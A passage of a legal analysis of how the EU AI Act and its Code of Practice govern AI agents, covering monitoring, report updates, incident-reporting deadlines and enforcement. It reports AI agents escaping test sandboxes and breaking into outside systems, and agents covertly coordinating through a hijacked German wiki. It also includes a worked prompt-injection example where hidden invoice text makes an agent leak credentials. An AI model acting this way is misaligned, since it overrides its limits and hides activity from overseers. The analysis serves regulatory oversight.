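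A provider's record should contain at least what appropriate monitoring would have revealed, even if the provider didn't look. Measure 10.1 doesn't itself require any research, but Measure 3.5 requires such monitoring. A company that stores its customers' tool lists and never examines them has a weak case for saying it didn't know what they contained.

### Privacy and trade secrets

More monitoring would catch more misuse, but most of what it caught would be innocent. Suppose a provider handles 50 million agent requests a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. Its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. Each day it flags

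90 genuine + 5,000 harmless = 5,090 requests

Fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. If staff read every flagged request, they will read thousands of harmless ones a day, some containing private information such as a freelance translator's bank details.

The Chapter doesn't override data-protection law. Its recitals describe it as complemented by other EU laws, and its example of logging is "privacy-preserving". Anthropic's study of tool calls is a reasonable example of how to monitor trends. Claude grouped similar calls, and the analysis left out groups with too few calls or customers. Anthropic also used privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Because of this protection, Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand to check Claude's work.

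For most purposes, a provider needs only aggregate counts. For example, it can find out what share of its customers' agents have a payment tool without staff reading individual requests. Staff have a much better reason to read those requests when a filter flags a possible attack on a bank than when the company is curious about a trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that overly broad monitoring could lead to surveillance of legitimate research. A security firm testing its own defences would be an obvious example.

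Builders also have a commercial worry, because their prompts and tool descriptions reveal how their products work and the provider may sell a competing agent. Measure 3.5 lets signatories use outside evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and bars them from training on the test runs without permission. It sets no similar limit on what signatories learn by monitoring customers, so a builder has to rely on its contract and on general law. Extending the limit to builders would be sensible. It would put little burden on an honest provider, and customers would have less reason to insist that nothing be stored.

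### When builders' changes require a new Model Report

Changes made by builders, like tools that the provider adds itself, can require the provider to update its Model Report if they materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. The examples in Measure 7.6 include material changes in the model's use or in its "integrations into AI systems". The timing of the update depends on who made the change. The table assumes that computer use undermines the original case for accepting the risks.

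| | The provider adds computer use | Builders add computer use |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | The provider's plan to release the change | The provider learning of the change |
| Deadline for the new assessment and report | Before the change reaches the market | A reasonable time after the provider learns of it |
| What customers have meanwhile | The old version | The same model with their own tools, unless the provider restricts it |

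Suppose someone publishes a free program in March that lets any model operate a screen, and 20,000 builders have connected it to the provider's model by May. The provider notices in June. It must then carry out the full assessment within a reasonable time, which the Code doesn't define, while the agents keep running. Once it has approved the updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to it.

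The difference in timing is fair when the provider couldn't have foreseen the change. It matters less than it seems when the change was foreseeable, because the tests before release should already have covered computer use. If they did, and the provider found the risk acceptable, the builders' program may not undermine that finding, in which case no update is due.

A provider could also publish the screen-control program itself, as a free library that runs on customers' machines. If the library gives builders an ability they previously lacked, a reasonable time to assess the change would normally be before publication, because the provider knows about it before anyone else does. The provider might argue that the assessment can wait because the model hasn't changed, but I don't find this convincing, at least in this case.

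Even without such a trigger, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Exceptions include cases where the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or where the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. A provider whose customers have given the model far more access to tools would struggle to rely on the second exception.

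OpenAI (2026) published its own version of these rules on 28 May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of the safety framework it maintains under the Code, differs from Measure 7.6 in ways that matter for agents:

- One of its examples of a reason to update is that the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. The Code's example covers integration into anyone's AI systems.
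- OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, whereas the Code requires the update unless an exception applies.
- OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. It doesn't mention tendencies or affordances.

Read literally, the summary would not require OpenAI to make a six-monthly update for a model that customers had connected to thousands of bank accounts, as long as the model's capabilities stayed the same. That reading may be unfair, because "use" could include customers' agents, the triggers are only examples, and the AI Office receives the full framework rather than the summary. But OpenAI signed the Code, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask about the difference in wording.

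### Restricting or withdrawing the model

Measure 4.2 applies when a provider finds that a risk is unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that it soon will be. The provider must then restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. It can adjust a licence or usage restrictions instead of withdrawing the model.

If the danger comes from agents, the provider can often start by restricting what lets the model act as one. It could switch off its hosted computer-use tool, reduce the number of requests a customer can send per minute, or reserve tool calling for vetted customers. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presents Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for security work, as a way to reduce misuse while still helping legitimate defenders. Such measures are enough only if they bring the risk back to an acceptable level.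 Switching off a hosted tool will achieve little if attackers can get the same result by writing their own program to turn the model's plain text replies into actions.

Competition makes it harder to withdraw a model. Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a provider consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have deployed unsafe ones. According to Uuk, the AI Office told signatories in July that they could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. A provider therefore can't justify keeping a dangerous agent model on sale just because a rival sells one.

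The invoice firm could lose access to its model through no fault of its own. A new filter against attacks on payment systems might block its requests because they often mention banks and account numbers. Measure 4.2 doesn't require the provider to warn customers or offer a replacement, and in an emergency a warning could also help attackers. The firm should keep a second model tested and ready, or at least know how it would pay suppliers by hand for a week.

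### Safeguards for agents that deal with other agents

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them. Its eight examples include tools for other actors and techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, communication protocols and incident monitoring.

These could all help the invoice firm if it received a message, claiming to be from a supplier's agent, that the supplier had changed banks. With reliable identification, the firm's program could check that the message came from that agent. A communication protocol could require a signed form for new bank details, so that the paying agent ignored any account number sent in ordinary text. A monitoring tool could pass on a warning from another firm that had received the same forged message an hour earlier.

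But they are examples, and a signatory can comply without building any of them if its other safeguards are adequate. A signatory that does rely on one must describe the safeguard and its limitations in the Model Report.

By late 2026, signatories had built some of the pieces, mostly for other reasons. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents publish descriptions of themselves and pass tasks to each other. Both came out before the final Code and are mainly meant to make different companies' products work together. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites so that a site can verify they come from OpenAI's product, but these signatures don't identify the agents that OpenAI's customers build.

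Watermarks reveal even less about whose agent wrote a text. In August 2026, Uuk reported Anthropic's announcement that future Claude models would mark their text to comply with the Act's transparency rules. The mark indicates how likely it is that Claude helped to write a text, but nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. If a fraudster's agent emailed the invoice firm, the mark might point to Claude but not to the fraudster. Very short texts are also a problem for watermarking. A co-chair of the drafting of the transparency code put the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and many emails about an invoice are shorter than that.

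OpenAI says it aims to give developers "signals, tools, and guidance", but it is referring to the developers' transparency obligations. The section on safety mitigations in its *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. It doesn't mention identification or protocols for customers' agents, or an incident monitor that customers could attach to them.

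A simpler tool would help with the problem Anthropic described in its API data. A provider could let builders attach the same random label to every request in one run of an agent. The provider could then see that a lookup, a changed account number and a payment belonged together, without storing more of the invoice than it does now. An attacker would leave the label off or change it with each request, so the provider would still need its other methods of detecting deliberate misuse.

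## What must be reported when an agent causes serious harm?

The provider of a model with systemic risk must tell the AI Office when an agent that runs on its model causes a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property. A provider that has signed the Safety and Security Chapter must send a first report within two to 15 days of learning that its model was involved. The agent's builder has no similar duty today, and most builders never will, so the provider may learn of an incident weeks late or not at all.

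### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it brings about any of these outcomes, "directly or indirectly":

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
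- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for agents. If an agent that orders supplies for a clinic leaves out a drug and a patient falls seriously ill, the agent's mistake led to the harm even if several people had a chance to notice it. Other terms are harder to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of them vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. For instance, the Act gives no figure for how much a firm must lose before the harm to its property is serious.

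Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to the Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, the duty arises when "the development or use of the model" causes the incident, and running the model in a customer's agent is a use of it.

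A single death can be a serious incident without being a systemic risk, although the rest of the Chapter deals with much larger harms. Providers of smaller models have no duty under Article 55, whatever an agent running on their model does.

### What a signatory sends, and by when

Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. The European Commission's text counts each of them from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

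| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when a signatory has no proof but suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It may miss them only in exceptional circumstances. The deadlines are presumably counted in calendar days, since the Chapter specifies business days elsewhere. The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a cyberattack, perhaps because authorities can still stop an attack from spreading.

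The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the available material on the model's role. It must also state what the signatory has done or plans to do, and what it recommends the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later, and must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that led to those outputs, and any safeguard that failed. The signatory need only provide this information to the best of its knowledge, but must note what it doesn't yet know.

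The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. Under the glossary's definition, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The signatory must keep its records for at least five years.

The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template follows the items in Commitment 9. A provider that hasn't signed the Chapter, such as Meta, can also use it, but is bound only by the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

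The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches doesn't fit the Act neatly, because the definition in Article 3(49) doesn't mention them and prevails over the Code's wording. A breach is therefore reportable only if it also leads to one of the four listed outcomes. Many serious breaches will, for example by destroying a company's data or exposing personal records that the law required someone to protect. If an agent breaks into a server but only looks around, a signatory could argue that it doesn't have to report it. A cautious signatory would report it anyway, since the Code's deadline is plainly meant to cover serious breaches.

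### A breach through a customer's agent

Suppose the invoice firm has sold its agent to the accountancy practice. A fraudster sends the practice an invoice with hidden text, and the agent replies with the practice's login details. The fraudster uses them to copy the payroll records of 3,000 people and wipe the practice's servers. Losing the servers is plausibly serious harm to property, which has a 15-day reporting deadline, but the incident is also a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline applies.

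| Date | What happens | Position of the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The agent sends the login details, and the fraudster gets in | It processed the agent's requests but knows of no breach |
| 4 March | The practice finds its servers empty and calls the firm | Still unaware |
| 12 March | The firm reads the agent's logs and finds the hidden text | Still unaware |
| 15 March | The firm writes to the model provider | The five-day clock starts |
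| 20 March | | First report due |
| 17 April and 15 May | | Updates due, if it sent the first report on 20 March |
| 20 May | The provider finishes its fix and its new risk assessment | The incident counts as resolved |
| 19 July | | Final report due |
| 19 July 2032 | | It may delete records dated the day of the final report |

The AI Office first hears from the provider 19 days after the breach, even though the provider meets its five-day deadline. The builder causes most of the delay, because it takes eight days to read its logs and another three to write to the provider. The builder breaks no rule in the AI Act by taking this long.

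The reporting period could start sooner, because signatories must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. If the provider reads in a newspaper on 8 March that an agent using its model leaked the practice's passwords, it has good reason to suspect a link and should report by 13 March. If nobody at the company reads the article, the company isn't aware of the leak, but it may have broken its commitment to review these sources. The AI Office could also argue that the resulting delay was "undue" under Article 55, since the Act doesn't make the duty to report depend on when the provider finds out.

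A vague message is harder to handle. The firm might write only that its agent "did something strange" and that a customer has lost data. The provider would need to ask which model version the agent used, when it made the calls and what the hidden text said. It should assume the reporting deadline keeps running while it waits for answers, because a first report may contain gaps. The provider of an open-weight model has no record of the agent's requests to compare with the firm's account, so it depends even more on what the firm kept.

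### What builders have to report

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to make it easier for builders, users and others to report serious incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. Signatories must do this by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". Having no channel of its own would defeat the purpose of the measure, although a signatory could read those two words as permission. A useful channel would be an address that staff check every day, with a short form asking for the model version, when the model was called and what harm occurred.

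The Code binds only its signatories, so it can't oblige the invoice firm to use the channel. A contract could, for instance by requiring customers to report a suspected serious incident within 48 hours. In the example, the AI Office would have received its first report 11 days earlier if the firm had written as soon as the practice called.

Builders have a statutory reporting duty only for high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 requires providers of these systems to promptly notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. The draft guidance doesn't cover model providers' separate duty under Article 55.

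The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), so Article 73 has no practical effect yet. The builder of a recruitment agent will have to report from December 2027, but the invoice firm will have to report only if its agent moves into a high-risk use.

Even then, the recruitment agent's builder will have to report to a national authority, not to the model provider. Likewise, the accountancy practice would probably have to tell its data-protection authority about the stolen payroll records within 72 hours, but that notice wouldn't reach the company whose model leaked the password. Two authorities can therefore have reports of an incident before the model provider's own reporting period has started.

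### The German website and RubyGems

Two cases that became public in September 2026 show how uncertain the threshold for reporting is. OpenAI did report the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. Both cases concern OpenAI's own agents, so OpenAI did not need a customer to tell it about them.

In May, OpenAI agents took over a little-used German-language site for programmers. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reports that they left about 18,000 messages on the site, which anyone can edit. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the agents used it for weeks to post messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity.

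OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. It called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning its models had acted in ways nobody intended, and said the industry should already have agreed on standards for reporting such events. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the Code don't cover this kind of event.

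Two days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says the report concerned the website. Regnier said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that providers must be precise about the measures they plan to take. He wouldn't say when the Commission had received OpenAI's report. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company confirmed it.

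It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the website incident. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had notified the AI Office of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face but not of the website incident. Regnier's remarks in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mention a report but don't identify the incident it covered. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, in which case several outlets misunderstood him.

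If OpenAI did file a report about the website, it probably did more than the law required. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the event with the definition of a serious incident and finds that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights law, and chatter on a dormant site is far from serious harm to property. It is also hard to call the event a cybersecurity breach, since the site let anyone post. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had reason to report anyway, because it had just told the public that it needed to disclose more and because, under the Chapter, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

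The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. According to Euractiv, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

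Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. The definition gives that reading considerable support, because a failed attack leads to none of the four outcomes. If the agents did get in and cause damage, OpenAI might have to report the incident. OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what its agents did, so the AI Office would have to rely on the company's account or investigate for itself. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

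The Commission's public statements have gone further than the definition of a serious incident strictly allows. After the website story, Regnier said it was not the first time that "control over AI agents has been lost" and that the Commission took the matter very seriously. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, but it isn't one of the outcomes listed in Article 3(49).

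OpenAI published its promised framework and further cases of misalignment on 16 September. The framework is meant to help the company report incidents faster. It is an internal policy, so it can't change what the Act requires, but it may lead OpenAI to disclose more events than the Act would.

### Many small failures

The threshold in Article 3(49) suits a single disaster better than a fault that does a little damage in many places. In an earlier example, a new model version made 40,000 firms' invoice agents send €200 million a month to the wrong accounts, about €5,000 per firm. Few people would call one firm's €5,000 loss serious harm to property, but the combined loss of €200 million surely is.

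The losses can be added together only if they count as one incident. The definition refers to the malfunctioning of "an AI system", and each firm that built its own agent has a separate system. On a literal reading, there were 40,000 minor malfunctions, and none had to be reported. If all the firms had used one agent hosted by the model provider, there would have been one malfunction of one system, with a loss of €200 million. It would be strange if the duty to report depended on who wrote the scaffolding, since the same model made the same mistake in both cases.

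The better reading is that the provider should treat the faulty version as one incident, because Article 3(49) covers harm that an incident indirectly leads to, and the Chapter calls for interpreting its terms in light of their purpose, with a focus on systemic risk. But the Code's only rule on grouping lets a signatory combine "multiple similar serious incidents" in one report, which assumes that each was serious by itself. The Commission could resolve this doubt with brief guidance.

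For fundamental rights, the threshold may instead be too low. The definition covers only serious harm to health, property or the environment, but it covers any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the invoice agent unlawfully emails one freelance translator's bank details to another, that could count as a serious incident on a literal reading. A provider with millions of users would then have to keep reporting misdirected emails, while the €200 million might go unreported.

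### What near misses add

Unlike the Act, the Code has a second category, the near miss, in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Suppose the invoice agent tries to send a fraudster €500,000, most of what the firm has, and the firm's software blocks the payment because it exceeds the cap. There is no serious incident because nobody has lost anything, but the model made the same mistake it would have made without the cap.

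A signatory doesn't have to report a near miss on its own. It must consider information about near misses when it identifies systemic risks, and it may have to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report because of them. Hennis counts these three uses of the term, but Measure 9.2 contains a fourth. It requires a signatory's report on a serious incident to include any connected patterns it has detected, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". The AI Office therefore learns about most near misses only after a serious incident, or when they lead to changes in a document that the signatory must send it.

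Near misses are useful because there are more of them. Suppose fraudsters send 100,000 hostile invoices a month to agents on one model, each for a sum large enough to ruin the firm. Hidden text redirects the model in 0.2% of cases, and the firms' own checks stop 95% of the resulting payments:

100,000 × 0.002 = 200 redirected payments, of which 190 are stopped and 10 go through

If a new version of the model is 20% easier to redirect, the firms will stop about 228 payments a month and lose about 12. Monthly counts typically vary by chance by about the square root of the count, which is 14 for the stopped payments and 3 for the lost ones. The increase of 38 in stopped payments is a clear warning, while the increase of two in lost payments looks like chance. But the firms' software stopped those payments, so the model provider will learn of the increase only if the firms report it.

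*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. The GovAI brief also recommends that regulators specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions. Both measures would help a provider work out whether its model was involved.

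Requiring companies to report every near miss involving an agent would be unworkable, because software constantly blocks agents' mistakes and a provider's filters flag thousands of harmless requests. Companies might also stop looking for failures they would have to report. A monthly count of blocked actions by type, with individual reports only for the most serious, would give the AI Office most of the benefit with much less work. Builders would need a simple way to contribute their own counts, and some assurance that the provider wouldn't suspend them over those counts.

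Even a mandatory near-miss rule might not cover the German website. A near miss requires that a serious incident could have happened, and it is hard to say what that incident would have been on a site full of agents' messages. Agents able to coordinate unnoticed for weeks might have used the site to plan something harmful, but if that possibility is enough, almost any unsupervised behaviour qualifies. A clearer rule for agents would name the behaviour itself, such as communicating through an unauthorised channel, and require a report whether or not harm was close.

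## Who enforces these duties, and do they reach agents still being tested?

The AI Office enforces the duties of model providers across the EU. It also supervises most agents built by the company that supplies the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the duties apply to an agent that is still being tested, and the AI Office's first cases about agents depend on the answer. The AI Act exempts testing before release, so it would be hard to defend fining a company because an agent escaped during testing. The AI Office has a stronger legal basis for asking how a company manages the risks of the models it sells.

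### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

The Commission formally holds the enforcement powers and acts through the AI Office. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists five powers that took effect on 2 August 2026: requesting information, getting access to models for evaluation, requiring corrective measures, asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, and imposing fines.

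The office usually starts by requesting information. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation that providers must keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance, and companies must answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send another request to a company that ignores the first, then fine the company if it still doesn't reply.

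If the answers are insufficient, or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or to the source code. The Article doesn't prescribe a test method, so the evaluators could give the model tools and a control loop as an agent builder would. Before the Commission had this power, IAPP quoted its spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that from August it would use it to ensure access, "if needed", to Anthropic's Mythos model.

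Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must take account of commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount.

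Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to start with less formal talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", and expects them to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that it has formal powers. According to Fortune (2026), 38 more people were to join the office to monitor AI companies, and the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

### Who supervises the agent itself

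The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote Article 75(1), which divides the supervision of AI systems. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider or corporate group developed both. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) justifies this by the Commission's existing competence over the models and by the systems' reach.

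| Product or company | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The general-purpose model inside any agent | AI Office |
| The invoice firm's agent, built on another company's model | National authority |
| An invoice agent sold by the model's own developer or a sister company | AI Office |
| An unrelated accountancy practice that uses that agent | National authority |
| The same developer's agent for managing a power grid | National authority |

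The power-grid agent falls under one of several exceptions for areas that already have specialised supervisors. Others cover AI in regulated products, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and banks.

Retraining a model can also change who supervises a builder. A builder that retrains a model heavily enough becomes the provider of the modified version. If it also sells an agent that runs on that version, it has arguably developed both the model and the system, so the AI Office would supervise both.

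The office has stronger powers over the agents it supervises than over models alone. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The Act's articles on models give it no comparable right to enter premises. An investigation into a developer's own agent could therefore let the office collect records in person, which it couldn't do if it were investigating only the model.

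For most builders, the split means that two authorities may have to investigate the same failure. If hidden text in a forged invoice redirects the invoice firm's agent, the national authority can examine the firm's software, but only the AI Office can decide whether the model's provider met its duties. Some national authorities may not be ready. When enforcement began, the European Commission warned that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

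### How a builder can complain about its model provider

Article 89(2) gives builders, as downstream providers, the right to complain to the AI Office that a model provider has infringed the Act. The complaint must give reasons, identify the provider's contact point, describe the facts and name the provisions concerned. The builder can add evidence it has gathered itself.

Suppose the invoice firm asks a signatory how often its model miscopies account numbers. The signatory has the figure but doesn't reply within the 14 days the Code allows. The firm could complain under Article 53(1)(b), attaching its request and the results of its own tests.

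The AI Office promises to treat complaints confidentially, according to the European Commission. That may not help much if only one customer has asked the provider about the issue, because the provider could guess who complained. A small firm building agents that depends on one provider might reasonably hesitate to complain.

Article 89(2) also sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond to a builder's complaint. But if a national authority asks the office to look into an agent that the office supervises, the office must tell it within four months whether it will act. A builder's complaint could lead the office to request information from the model provider, but the builder can't get compensation by complaining.

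The accountancy practice that bought the invoice agent can't use this channel because it doesn't build AI systems. The AI Office has a separate complaint tool for the public, but it covers the AI systems the office supervises, not the models inside other companies' products. Employees of model providers have a whistleblower tool. The practice's best course is probably to tell the invoice firm what went wrong and ask it to complain.

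### Two escapes during testing

The AI Office's first test came from two companies' own disclosures, not a builder's complaint. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that both companies were testing their models' cyber abilities when the models reached the public internet.

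JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies had told EU officials about the incidents. OpenAI did so through an incident report. Foo's Reuters article, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reports that Commission officials said on the day of Anthropic's announcement that they were in talks with both companies. This was two days before the AI Office's powers took effect.

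The companies, not their customers, had built or chosen the environments in which these agents were tested, so a division of responsibility between model provider and agent builder does not explain what went wrong. The legal difficulty is that, by most accounts, the models were not yet on sale.

### When the AI Office asked for information

News reports date the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to either August or October. The most likely explanation is that there were two rounds.

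The Commission sent its first information requests in the week of 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, its head of technology policy, told Euractiv that this was the first use of its new powers. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients, but Euractiv's more detailed account gives that number for separate requests about copyright.

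The Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the August recipients, but it confirmed that it had been in contact with both about cybersecurity, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Virkkunen said some providers didn't get the security request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. They could include OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had been talking to since July.

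The second round concerned the break-ins. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. Yicai also gives October, but it may be relying on the same report. The Commission's own account of the Scientific Panel's November meeting is better support, as it confirms that the panel contributed questions to requests about loss-of-control incidents. According to the Commission, the panel had held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October.

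Virkkunen's speeches that month make the dates harder to follow. In Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that she didn't name the companies. On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The AI Office had sent them requests after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

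Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". As of early December, the Commission has not announced proceedings or any finding that either company broke the law, and opening proceedings would not be such a finding.

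### What Article 2(8) exempts

Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. These activities must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) includes his remarks in its summary of the Euronews article.

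The Act's definitions support him. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for its own use in the EU. A developer whose agent escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone, and the agent's intended purpose is unlikely to include breaking into other people's servers.

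An unnamed Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Euronews noted that the platform operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

This position is hard to find in the Act's text. A significant impact on the EU market helps determine which risks a provider must manage, but not whether a model is on the market. The Commission reportedly compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory, but the comparison gives its position little support. A laboratory that lets a virus escape is accountable under the rules for laboratories, whereas Article 2(8) excludes AI research, testing and development from the Act until the model or system is placed on the market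 or put into service.

The Commission could instead argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the agent reaches a real company, but the word "testing" is a problem here too. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accidental escape hardly fits this definition. The argument would be stronger if a developer had deliberately let an unreleased agent work on live websites to see how it performed.

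### The argument from the model's whole lifecycle

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55(1)(b). It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks that arise when a company develops such a model, places it on the market or uses it. It would be odd to list development first if nothing before release could matter. Two of the Act's recitals also refer to the model's entire lifecycle, one on how systemic risks arise and the other on what providers should do about them.

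OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted this approach by signing the Code. In its Safety and Security Chapter, signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout the model lifecycle, including during development before release. They commit to lighter evaluations at set points and to adequate security throughout. The Chapter's security measures treat models as a possible insider threat and include running them in sandboxes.

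However, the Code can't widen the Act, and a recital can't override an article. A company is a model's provider only if it places that model on the market. If a developer loses control of a model in a test and never releases it, the developer isn't that model's provider, whatever the Code recommends.

Articles 2(8) and 55 are easier to reconcile if the company later releases the model. The test stays outside the Act, but on release the company becomes the model's provider and must have assessed its systemic risks, including those found during development. If the company sold the model without finding out why it had escaped a test, the AI Office could reasonably call the assessment inadequate and cite the escape as evidence. The infringement would be the inadequate assessment of a model on sale.

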